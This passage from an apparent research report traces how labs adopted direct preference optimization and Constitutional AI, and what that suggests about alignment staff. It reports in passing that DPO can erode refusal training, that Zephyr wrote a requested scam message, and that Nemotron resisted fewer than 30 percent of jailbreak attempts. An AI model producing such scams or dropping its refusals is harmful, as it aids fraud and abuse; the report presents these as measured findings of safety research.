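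Tunstall and colleagues trained four versions to see what each step contributed, and tested them on two chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage that win. They ran DPO for only one epoch in this experiment.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
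|---|---|---|
| DPO without supervised fine-tuning | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more of it on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| Final Zephyr model (three epochs of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.6 |

The most important result is in the third row, where imitating the best answers in UltraFeedback made the model worse. Learning from the contrast between better and worse answers improved it, so the preference pairs contained useful information that the good examples alone did not. Supervised fine-tuning was still necessary, because without it the model never learned the format of a conversation.

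Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain from DPO as large on both benchmarks, but their table supports this only for MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, one epoch of DPO added 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. The AlpacaEval score improved more clearly in the final model, which was trained for longer. That model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which is usually a sign that a model has memorised its data, but its chat scores did not fall.

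The final Zephyr model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, beating the 6.86 of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times as large and had been trained using RLHF with a great deal of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr was slightly behind Llama 2 Chat, with 90.6 against 92.7. GPT-3.5 (7.94) and GPT-4 (8.99) scored higher on MT-Bench, and Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Some of its lead over other small models came from its Mistral base model rather than from DPO, since Mistral's own chat version of that model had already scored 6.84 on MT-Bench.

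### Tülu 2

A month later the Allen Institute for AI tried the same recipe on a much larger model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on about 326,000 examples and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. They copied Zephyr's learning rate, β, batch size and number of epochs. Settings that suit a small model often fail on a large one, and they were surprised that these worked at every size. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the first 70-billion-parameter run to converge used Zephyr's settings unchanged, and that no first run had succeeded before in his career. The run took about a week on 512 cores of TPU chips, which Google provided free through a research programme.

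The team published scores from before and after DPO:

| Model size | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MT-Bench | Multilingual questions (TydiQA) | Toxic answers (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 → 85.1 | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 7.0% → 0.5% |
| 13 billion | 78.9 → 89.5 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 1.7% → 1.1% |
| 70 billion | 86.6 → 95.1 | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 0.5% → 0.2% |

DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 8 to 11 points at every model size and hardly changed results on general knowledge. The 70-billion-parameter model had the best MT-Bench score of any open-weight model at the time. But DPO also cut its score on multilingual questions by a third, which lowered its average over all seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1. Ivison and colleagues suspected that their mostly English training data caused the loss and suggested mixing in other languages. The loss grew with model size,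 so Zephyr's 7-billion-parameter experiments might have shown little of it.

Both teams did well on the four grades of adoption. Each used DPO in a released model and tested its effect, and Ivison and colleagues reported what it made worse as well as what it improved. Neither team changed the DPO loss, though Meta later did for Llama 3.

### What the teams did not have to build

Zephyr's team also used Transformer Reinforcement Learning (TRL), a free library from its own company with a working implementation of DPO. Tunstall and colleagues combined it with two other free packages that save memory and time on large training runs. They then published their code, processed datasets, full settings and tutorials as the "alignment handbook". Later users could rerun the whole recipe without deriving the loss or guessing a learning rate. Cohen and Levinthal had expected innovations built into equipment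 to be similarly easy to adopt.

The Allen Institute used a different implementation of DPO from TRL's because the Google chips it had for free required different software. It took the preference data and a few hyperparameter values from Zephyr. The values may well have been more useful than the code would have been, since DPO's loss takes only a few lines to write.

Even with these packages, users had to make several decisions for themselves:

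- **The starting point.** Rafailov and colleagues recommended that anyone using preference data from other models should first fine-tune on the preferred answers, so that the starting model resembles the source of the data. Tunstall and colleagues began from their UltraChat model instead, and it worked.
- **When to stop.** On the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, the first epoch added 5 points on AlpacaEval, the second 4 and the third very little. Lambert admitted in Interconnects that the team kept the third "for mostly vibes reasons".
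- **Whether the test is still fair.** UltraFeedback includes questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthfulness. Tunstall and colleagues reported a TruthfulQA score for Zephyr that was the best of the small models they compared. Ivison and colleagues noticed the overlap and left the benchmark out whenever a comparison included a model trained on UltraFeedback.

The Allen Institute kept DPO in its next recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), as the middle stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It released a separate model for each stage, up to 405 billion parameters, along with the training code, the datasets and a tool for removing test questions from training data. Advice on how to build preference pairs has kept changing, so a downloaded recipe can quickly become outdated. Lambert reports that in late 2024 developers thought it important to include answers from the model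 they were training. In 2025 the teams behind two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently chose to take every preferred answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a very weak model of the same family.

The two teams were also better connected than most users of a free library. Tunstall and colleagues credit seven people with writing TRL, and six of them co-wrote the Zephyr paper. One of the six, Lambert, also co-wrote the Tülu 2 paper. Both teams thanked members of the Stanford group for discussing DPO with them. They could get answers to questions that the DPO paper did not cover, and some of their knowledge moved between the two organisations with Lambert.

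This makes it hard to say whether the cases count for or against the importance of alignment staff. Neither organisation appears in the company counts of safety researchers. Hugging Face's team took its name from alignment research, but it mostly built chat models that people would find useful, which is closer to what general training staff do. The cases show that people with this background could adopt DPO within weeks of getting good data, at modest cost and without a large safety department, but not that anyone could have done it first.

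### Chat scores and safety

Nearly all the evidence that these models were good comes from GPT-4's ratings, and GPT-4 had also rated the answers in UltraFeedback. A model trained on GPT-4's ratings should do well when GPT-4 is used to evaluate it, which Lambert, writing in Interconnects, called a possible form of contamination. Tunstall and colleagues warned that GPT-4 gives higher ratings to long answers and to models trained on its own output. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, Zephyr's answers were almost twice as long as those of the equivalent Tülu 2 model, and DPO made the largest Tülu 2's answers 40 percent longer. Zephyr scored 90.6 on AlpacaEval in its own paper but 86.3 when Ivison and colleagues tested it with a fixed version of GPT-4, a gap as large as some of the improvements at issue.

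There is less evidence on safety, and the results vary more. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had trained Zephyr to be helpful and had not considered whether it produced harmful output. Ivison and colleagues later tested Zephyr on ToxiGen, which uses hateful prompts to elicit toxic text about particular groups. Zephyr produced toxic text 64 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and 0 percent for Llama 2 Chat.

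Zephyr and Tülu 2 had nearly identical DPO training, so the difference between the models must come from earlier steps. Interconnects points to the filter that removed unhelpful replies from UltraChat, which also removed examples of a model declining to answer. The base models also differed, but results within the Tülu family suggest that fine-tuning data can matter this much on its own. Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters gave toxic output 77 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, 40 percent after training on the Allen Institute's older data, and 7 percent after training on the newer mix. DPO then reduced this to 0.5 percent. A chat benchmark will barely show whether the training before DPO was good or bad.

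ToxiGen covers only one kind of harm and does not test whether a model helps with fraud or weapons. Ivison and colleagues left the effect of DPO on refusals to future work. When Tunstall and colleagues asked Zephyr to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. They thought that adding examples of such attacks to the preference data would probably help. UltraFeedback contained no such examples because Cui and colleagues had deliberately left out conversations about safety. They warned that models trained on it might still behave badly if provoked.

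A lack of skill doesn't explain these gaps very well. Tunstall and colleagues did say that safety data would be harder to create with their method, but they and Cui and colleagues both acknowledged what was missing. Lambert also thought some toxicity was acceptable in a downloadable model if whoever offered it as a product added filters. Both teams may simply have wanted better open chat models and tested for that. A commercial motive could also lead developers to adopt the useful part of a technique and leave the safety part for later, but it fits less well here because the Allen Institute is a nonprofit and Hugging Face gave Zephyr away. An alignment researcher on the Zephyr team might have added a toxicity test before release, which would have cost far less than the training run.

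## Direct preference optimization at Meta, NVIDIA and the frontier labs

Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba described how they used DPO in reports from June and July 2024, about eight months after Zephyr. Meta and NVIDIA changed the DPO loss, which the small teams had used unchanged. By 2026, few published recipes for leading models included DPO. Nathan Lambert suspects that most labs now have the engineers to do something better. If he is right, developers may skip a method because their staffs are strong, so we can't treat non-adoption as a sign of a weak staff.

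Meta had released smaller Llama 3 models before its report came out, and large developers release new model families only occasionally, so the later dates don't show that these developers were slow to adopt direct preference optimization.

### Six rounds of training for Llama 3

Meta explained how it trained Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Zephyr's team had run DPO once, on a public dataset. Meta repeated the following steps six times:

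1. Annotators held conversations with Meta's latest models. At each turn two different models answered, and the annotator chose the better answer and rated how much better it was, on a four-level scale. Sometimes the annotator then edited the better answer to improve it further.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far.
3. For each prompt, the best current model wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked one. This is called rejection sampling.
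4. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on the winning answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human writing.
5. It ran DPO on the newest comparisons.
6. It averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings. The best models then answered the annotators' prompts in the next round.

Meta trained a reward model even though DPO's main attraction was that it doesn't need one. Meta had dropped reinforcement learning but still wanted an automatic way to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. It also kept human annotators, whom the Zephyr recipe had replaced with GPT-4. A small developer could easily copy Meta's loss function but would struggle to repeat its six rounds of human annotation.

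Meta used only recent comparisons for DPO because the answers in them came from models close to the one being trained. Older comparisons would have taught the model to choose between answers it no longer wrote. For both the reward model and DPO, Meta also discarded pairs when the annotator saw little difference between the two answers.

Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially on benchmarks like IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Meta gave no figures for this comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how carefully Meta had tuned PPO. Meta already had experience with PPO when it chose DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), a set of lecture slides, lists PPO as part of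 each round of training for Llama 2, the previous generation.

### Meta's changes to the loss

Meta made two changes to DPO. The first was to exclude formatting tokens, the special markers that show where a message begins and ends, from the loss. Both answers in a preference pair contain these markers, so including them makes the loss push their probability up in one answer and down in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict was why its models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

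The other change helped to keep the preferred answer from becoming less likely during training, as it did in result B of the worked example in the Zephyr case. Meta added a second term that rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability:

DPO loss − 0.2 × log π(preferred|x)

The new term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.2. If the preferred answer is 50 word pieces long and we average the term over them, the answer's log-probability of −45 in result A adds 0.18 to the loss, and its log-probability of −55 in result B adds 0.22. Training now favours result A, even though both results had the same DPO loss.

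Meta took the extra term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper by researchers at Meta and New York University. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell during ordinary DPO. It rose when they added the term, and accuracy on test questions was higher. Meta's product team could therefore draw on colleagues who had already studied this flaw in DPO. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea that a firm's own research helps it use outside methods, although this research was about mathematical accuracy rather than safety.

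### NVIDIA's reward-aware version

NVIDIA trains open-weight models under the name Nemotron. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) described the same fault a month before Meta did. As the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers grew, both probabilities fell steadily, even when the preferred answers were good. Long training also led to overfitting, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another.

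NVIDIA, too, added a supervised term on the preferred answers. Other models had written the answers, so NVIDIA reasoned that without this term the model could drift far from the data. Because the term makes the model imitate the preferred answers, NVIDIA used a reward model to select pairs in which those answers were good in themselves.

NVIDIA tried values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003 and learning rates of at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. Meta used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, both more than thirty times NVIDIA's highest. Zephyr's settings had worked unchanged on Tülu 2, but there was evidently no standard set that every large developer could copy.

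NVIDIA then developed a variant, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). DPO takes into account which answer is better but not by how much. Even if a rejected answer is nearly as good as the preferred one, DPO pushes them as far apart as it can, and the model "unlearns" a good answer. RPO uses the difference between the reward model's two scores as a target for β times the margin, and the loss rises again beyond that target. A score difference of 0.2 gives a target implied preference of about 55 percent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 percent.

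NVIDIA ran DPO once and then RPO three times, and published scores for each stage:

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After one round of RPO | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (MT-Bench, corrected version) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
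| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

DPO barely changed the IFEval score, even with NVIDIA's correction, while the first round of RPO raised it by 16.5 points. We can't credit the new loss with the whole gain, because the data changed too. NVIDIA ran DPO on 160,000 examples and RPO on 300,000 selected with a looser quality filter.

The report also shows why job titles are a poor way to identify alignment staff. NVIDIA credits 33 people as its "alignment team", including the lead developers of a content-safety dataset and of a tool that scans models for security weaknesses. But most of the team's work described in the report was on coding, mathematics and chat, and we would count the people who did it as general training staff.

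NVIDIA used preference training for safety. It removed potentially unsafe prompts from its supervised data but kept them among the preference prompts, so that the model could learn to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The final model gave few unsafe answers in one test, about as few as a Llama 3 model, but it resisted fewer than 30 percent of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The stage-by-stage scores don't cover refusals, so we can't tell from them what DPO or RPO contributed to either result.

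### Why preferred answers become less likely

Several groups noticed the falling probabilities of preferred answers in 2024, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) cites six papers from that year that had reported them. Researchers at Google showed in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) that a model can reach the lowest possible DPO loss while giving almost no probability to any preferred answer in its training data.

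Razin and colleagues at Princeton University studied where the lost probability goes. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a model with 1 billion parameters to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 percent to 1 percent, and the words that became more likely included "Yes", the opposite of the intended answer.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model represents words as lists of numbers, with similar words having similar values. DPO pushes the model towards "No" and away from "Never". What the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out, so the model is pushed in the direction of the difference between them. An unrelated or opposite word may happen to lie in that direction. The effect is therefore worst when the two answers in a pair are alike.

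Direct preference optimization can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose answers the model represented most similarly prevented the damage and worked better than adding a supervised term like Meta's and NVIDIA's.

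Llama 3 and Nemotron did not necessarily lose their refusals in this way. Meta had discarded pairs that its annotators judged to be close in quality, which may have removed some of the pairs that cause the problem, though two answers of similar quality can have different internal representations. But a developer that tracked only chat scores could easily have missed a loss of refusals. Finding it required testing refusals before and after DPO, which is ordinary work for a safety researcher.

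Other researchers have changed the DPO loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Google DeepMind, sets a fixed target of 1/(2β) for the margin, which DPO would keep increasing without limit. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would treat a margin of 15 as an error. DPO-Positive, one of the variants listed in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), adds a penalty when the preferred answer loses probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* proposed another fix for this problem as recently as May 2026. Lambert thinks these variants matter far less than the base model and the data.

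### The limits of a fixed dataset

DPO has another weakness that no small change to the loss will fully remove. It trains only on the answers in its dataset, whereas PPO penalizes drift from the starting model on text the model writes during training.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Tsinghua University, gives a minimal example with three possible answers. The starting model gives each of the first two 50 percent of the time and never gives the third, which is terrible. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities, so it reaches its minimum whenever the second has a probability of zero. A model that gives the first answer 10 percent of the time and the terrible one 90 percent of the time therefore minimizes the DPO loss. PPO can't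 produce that model, because its penalty for an answer that the starting model never gives is infinite.

DPO permits the outcome in this example, but it is unusual because a real model gives every answer some probability and training starts from a sensible place. The practical remedy is to collect new preference pairs from the model as it changes, as Meta did between rounds. Alibaba went further with its Qwen models. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes running DPO first on a prepared dataset and then "online", where the model wrote several answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and the worst as the next preference pair.

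For the following generation, Alibaba kept DPO for the prepared data but replaced it in the online stage. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), it used DPO for mathematics, coding, logic and instruction-following, where a correct answer often exists but is hard to identify with a reward model. Alibaba had the model answer new questions, then checked the results by running code or comparing them with known solutions. It paired answers that passed, as the preferred examples, with answers that failed. This produced about 150,000 pairs, which people and automated systems also reviewed. For qualities that a reward model can score more reliably, such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness, Alibaba used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

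### DPO and PPO in the comparisons of 2024

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods in practice. For safety, they used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a dataset in which each pair of answers has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. For coding, they used a 34-billion-parameter model and problems from programming competitions. "Iterative DPO" in the table means the model wrote new answers between rounds of training.

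| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, relative to a reference model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory coding problems solved (APPS) | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Harder coding problems solved (CodeContest) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO could make a model safe, but only after considerable work on the data. The first attempt reached a safety rate of 55.4 percent. Xu and colleagues raised it to 71.8 percent by first fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the same dataset, and to 95.8 percent by removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. The model was still less helpful than the PPO version. On the harder coding problems, DPO produced meaningless fragments of code.

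PPO did better on coding partly because test cases show whether a program works, so it received an almost perfect reward and did not have to rely on a learned reward model. The coding results are therefore weaker evidence of how the two methods compare on ordinary preference data. When GPT-4 compared answers from models trained on Anthropic's public preference data, it chose PPO's answer 42 percent of the time and DPO's 30 percent, with the rest tied.

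Xu and colleagues also showed that PPO required skill, and that a developer who didn't know how to adjust it would have done better to skip it. With a small batch size and without a standard step that rescales the rewards, PPO cut the share of introductory coding problems solved from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. Rescaling brought it back to 38.1 percent, a larger batch raised it to 42.3, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4.

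The Allen Institute for AI made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 separately with each method on five preference datasets, using the same data for both and at most 60,908 examples, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. Before preference training, Tülu 2 averaged 56.8 overall and 91.8 on safety.

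| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic's human preferences | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more. In a wider test of 14 datasets with DPO alone, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

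PPO also led by an average of 2.3 points on safety, but only because of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote for the answer they prefer. Without that dataset, DPO would have been slightly ahead. Ivison and colleagues suspected that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. PPO limited the damage from that data, but a developer could have avoided most of it by choosing a different dataset.

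These results and Meta's finding that DPO did better can both be right. Meta's model was about thirty times as large as the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, and at that size PPO's extra networks and constant generation take much more compute. Meta also refreshed its data five times, which reduces DPO's main disadvantage. Both findings are now dated, since neither covers the large-scale reinforcement learning that developers have used since 2025.

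### Where DPO survived in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute kept DPO after Tülu 3, even though its own study had favoured PPO. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute explained that DPO could still improve the model after imitation had stopped helping, a reason that has little to do with saving effort. It had fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, until further imitation made the results worse. It then paired each of the same texts with a much worse answer, and DPO training on these pairs improved the model further. This approach is called delta learning because the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either of them is.

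Other developers with modest resources also used DPO. Lambert lists SmolLM 3, a small model that Hugging Face released in July 2025 and trained with DPO on written-out reasoning. For its LFM2 models of November 2025, Liquid AI used a version of DPO that corrects for answer length, followed by reinforcement learning. Some of the DPO data came from the model being trained.

A DPO recipe that works on one model can fail on another with a different architecture. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's preference pairs and finding that plain DPO made the model less accurate. The same recipe had not caused this problem on a model with a conventional design. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, and its training includes mechanisms that spread the work evenly among them. The developers had set these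 mechanisms for much higher learning rates than DPO uses. When they switched them off for the DPO stage, the model's answers improved and it kept its reasoning ability. Diagnosing the fault took people who understood the architecture, even though the data and the loss were publicly available.

The gains can also depend on how the preference data is made. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a small Olmo model gained much more from its original preference mix than from datasets whose answers all came from one strong model and one weak model.

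NVIDIA has narrowed its use of DPO. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that also handles images, audio and video, it combined DPO with a second loss that classifies each answer as good or bad. It applied this mixture to visual tasks first, before four rounds of reinforcement learning. Lambert dates NVIDIA's use of the mixture to the first Nemotron 3 models, in December 2025. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the overview of the model family, presents reinforcement learning across many kinds of tasks as the core of NVIDIA's post-training.

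By October 2026, NVIDIA had returned to RLHF for the part of training closest to DPO's original purpose. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a separate model trained mainly with RLHF to chat well and match human preferences. The reward model used in this training writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer.

Such teachers are part of multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a recipe that spread in 2026. The developer trains several specialist models, for instance in mathematics, coding and chat. A general model then writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist corrects it word by word. Lambert and Timbers trace the method to MiMo Flash v2 in January and report that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used at least ten specialists. They say other 2026 models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, relied on stages of reinforcement learning instead.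 Their summaries of 2026 recipes list no DPO stage.

### Do stronger developers skip DPO because they can?

In his lecture on DPO, Lambert asks why such a simple and successful method comes up so rarely at the frontier. He hypothesizes that most labs have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He knows the smaller developers' side best because he worked on several of the models that used DPO.

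The 2024 comparisons support him on peak performance, modestly for chat and strongly for coding. In Xu and colleagues' study, PPO could halve a model's score or raise it by 15 percent depending on a few adjustments, so engineering skill could decide who benefits. NVIDIA's history also fits his view, since the company moved from DPO to its own variant, and then to RLHF for its chat specialist, as its post-training grew more elaborate.

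In 2024 Meta had plenty of engineers and experience with PPO, but it chose DPO because DPO worked better and needed less compute. Developers with ample resources therefore don't always choose the more complicated method. The Allen Institute has far fewer engineers, but it had also run PPO successfully, and it used reinforcement learning in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. It kept DPO because the method added something that imitation no longer could. This fits another of Lambert's suggestions better, that DPO is most useful in recipes that learn from the outputs of many other models.

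Developers' goals also changed. In 2025 and 2026 they wanted models that could reason at length and act as agents, and they could often check the results automatically. They would have had good reason to move to reinforcement learning even with no more engineers than before. Separating this explanation from Lambert's would require comparing DPO with current methods on the same model and data, at several levels of engineering effort.

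There is even less evidence about the frontier labs. Lambert and Timbers write only that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have rejected DPO, used it in an early stage, or used it to train a specialist model whose behaviour they then passed on to another model. We don't know whether they used it in released models. Google's researchers clearly understood the method, since they proved some of its defects and proposed alternatives.

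If Lambert is even partly right, adoption lag is a poor measure of absorptive capacity for a method like DPO. A developer with no working form of RLHF gains a lot from DPO and should adopt it quickly. One that already runs PPO well gains less and may reasonably wait or decline. Counting the second developer as slow would make a large, skilled staff look like a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would include only developers that the method would have helped, or would look for evidence that a developer had tested the method and had a reason to reject it. Meta met the second criterion with PPO, which it tried again for Llama 3 and left out.

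## Constitutional AI at Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI

Constitutional AI is harder to copy than direct preference optimization because it needs a model that can judge its own answers, a large stock of harmful prompts and, in its full form, a reinforcement learning pipeline. Anthropic developed it mainly to make models safer, so it is a better test of the alignment-staff prediction than a method that mostly raises chat scores. Google reported using it in a released model after a year, and DeepSeek after two. OpenAI had something similar within three months, which was probably too soon for it to have copied Anthropic.

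### From a harmful answer to a trained model

Anthropic trained its previous assistant on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. It often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the human judgements of helpfulness but replaced those of harm with judgements from a model guided by written principles. They wrote 16 principles for revising answers and 16 for comparing them, and called the collection a constitution.

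The process starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost any request. One prompt in the paper asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi:

1. The helpful model answers the prompt. It cheerfully recommends an app (an invented one) that will do the job.
2. The developer adds an instruction, drawn at random from the constitution, to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
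3. A matching instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises strongly against the hacking and mentions possible legal trouble.
4. The model repeats the critique and revision three more times, with a newly drawn principle each time.
5. The developer takes a model that has only learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on the prompt followed by the revised answers. The critiques and instructions are gone from these examples, so the new model learns to give the better answer straight away.

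Anthropic did this for 182,831 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. Anthropic also added the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests to the training data so that the new model would stay useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi prompt. Another model, the feedback model, is given a principle and a multiple-choice question with the two answers as options A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The developer takes the probabilities the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a label of p = 0.75 in favour of A.

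These labels train a reward model, much as human verdicts did in the 2022 recipe. With a label between 0 and 1, the natural form of the loss is

−p log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A))

and it is lowest when the two scores differ by log(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.75 the target is a gap of 1.1. If the developer rounded the label up to 1, no gap would be large enough, and the reward model would learn to be certain about close calls. Bai and colleagues found that the unrounded labels worked much better.

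Anthropic also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This reasoning usually led to a probability close to 0 or 1, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Anthropic therefore restricted every probability to between 40 and 60 percent, which limits the target gap to about 0.4.

The reward model's training data contained 182,831 of these AI comparisons on harm and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF.

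### What Anthropic found

Crowdworkers talked with pairs of models of up to 52 billion parameters and made 18,409 comparisons. They judged the second-stage models significantly less harmful than those trained with human feedback on harm, and the second-stage models almost never gave evasive answers. A first-stage model, trained only on revisions, was less harmful than the purely helpful model but more harmful than the one trained on human judgements of harm. A developer without reinforcement learning could therefore get some of the benefit by using only the first stage.

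The comparison with human feedback was somewhat uneven. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question. The older models were trained on labels from workers who had not received that instruction, so those models had learned to dodge questions, which the new test penalised. New human labels might have closed some of the gap, but collecting them takes time, and Anthropic wanted to be able to change a model's objective by editing a few sentences.

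The critiques were often inaccurate, and for large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores, but Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied, which helps reinforcement learning.

The length of training mattered more. Models trained too long became harsh, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Someone has to read the answers to notice these faults, because the reward model gives the faulty answers high scores.

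Anthropic published the principles, the example prompts and sample answers. Bai and colleagues expected outsiders to find the supervised stage easier to use because it doesn't require efficient reinforcement learning on a large model. Their division of labour fits the view that general training staff do much of the work of adopting a new technique. The paper has 51 authors, but Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues, one of whom, Yuntao Bai, designed and ran most of the experiments. Many of the others had built the systems for pretraining, reinforcement learning, sampling and running the computing cluster. A lab that already had such systems could have tried the method with a few researchers.

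### Google's study and Gemini

Google researchers first posted *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) in September 2023, nine months after Anthropic's paper. They credited Anthropic with the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but pointed out that it had not compared AI and human feedback directly. Anthropic's models had also gone through the revision stage, so nobody could tell how much the AI comparisons had contributed.

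Lee and colleagues trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on preference labels from either people or the largest PaLM 2, without Constitutional AI's critiques and revisions. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers had the largest PaLM 2 compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. People then evaluated the trained models.

| Training | Preferred to supervised fine-tuning, summaries | Preferred to supervised fine-tuning, helpful dialogue | Harmless answers |
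|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 64% |
| Human feedback | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI feedback | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The small differences in the two middle columns are not statistically significant. AI labels did as well as human labels at less than a tenth of the estimated cost. They did better on harmlessness, but evaluators rated each answer simply as harmless or harmful, and a model can score well by evading every difficult question. Anthropic had designed its method to prevent such evasion, so Google's harmlessness result does not show that AI feedback alone solves the problem.

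Google's study also gave the judge little written guidance. The judge received either a bare question about which answer was better or detailed rating instructions like those companies give human raters. Lee and colleagues therefore tested one component of Constitutional AI, the AI comparisons, more carefully than its inventors had. Among the four grades of adoption, this counts as a test for effect, although not in a released model.

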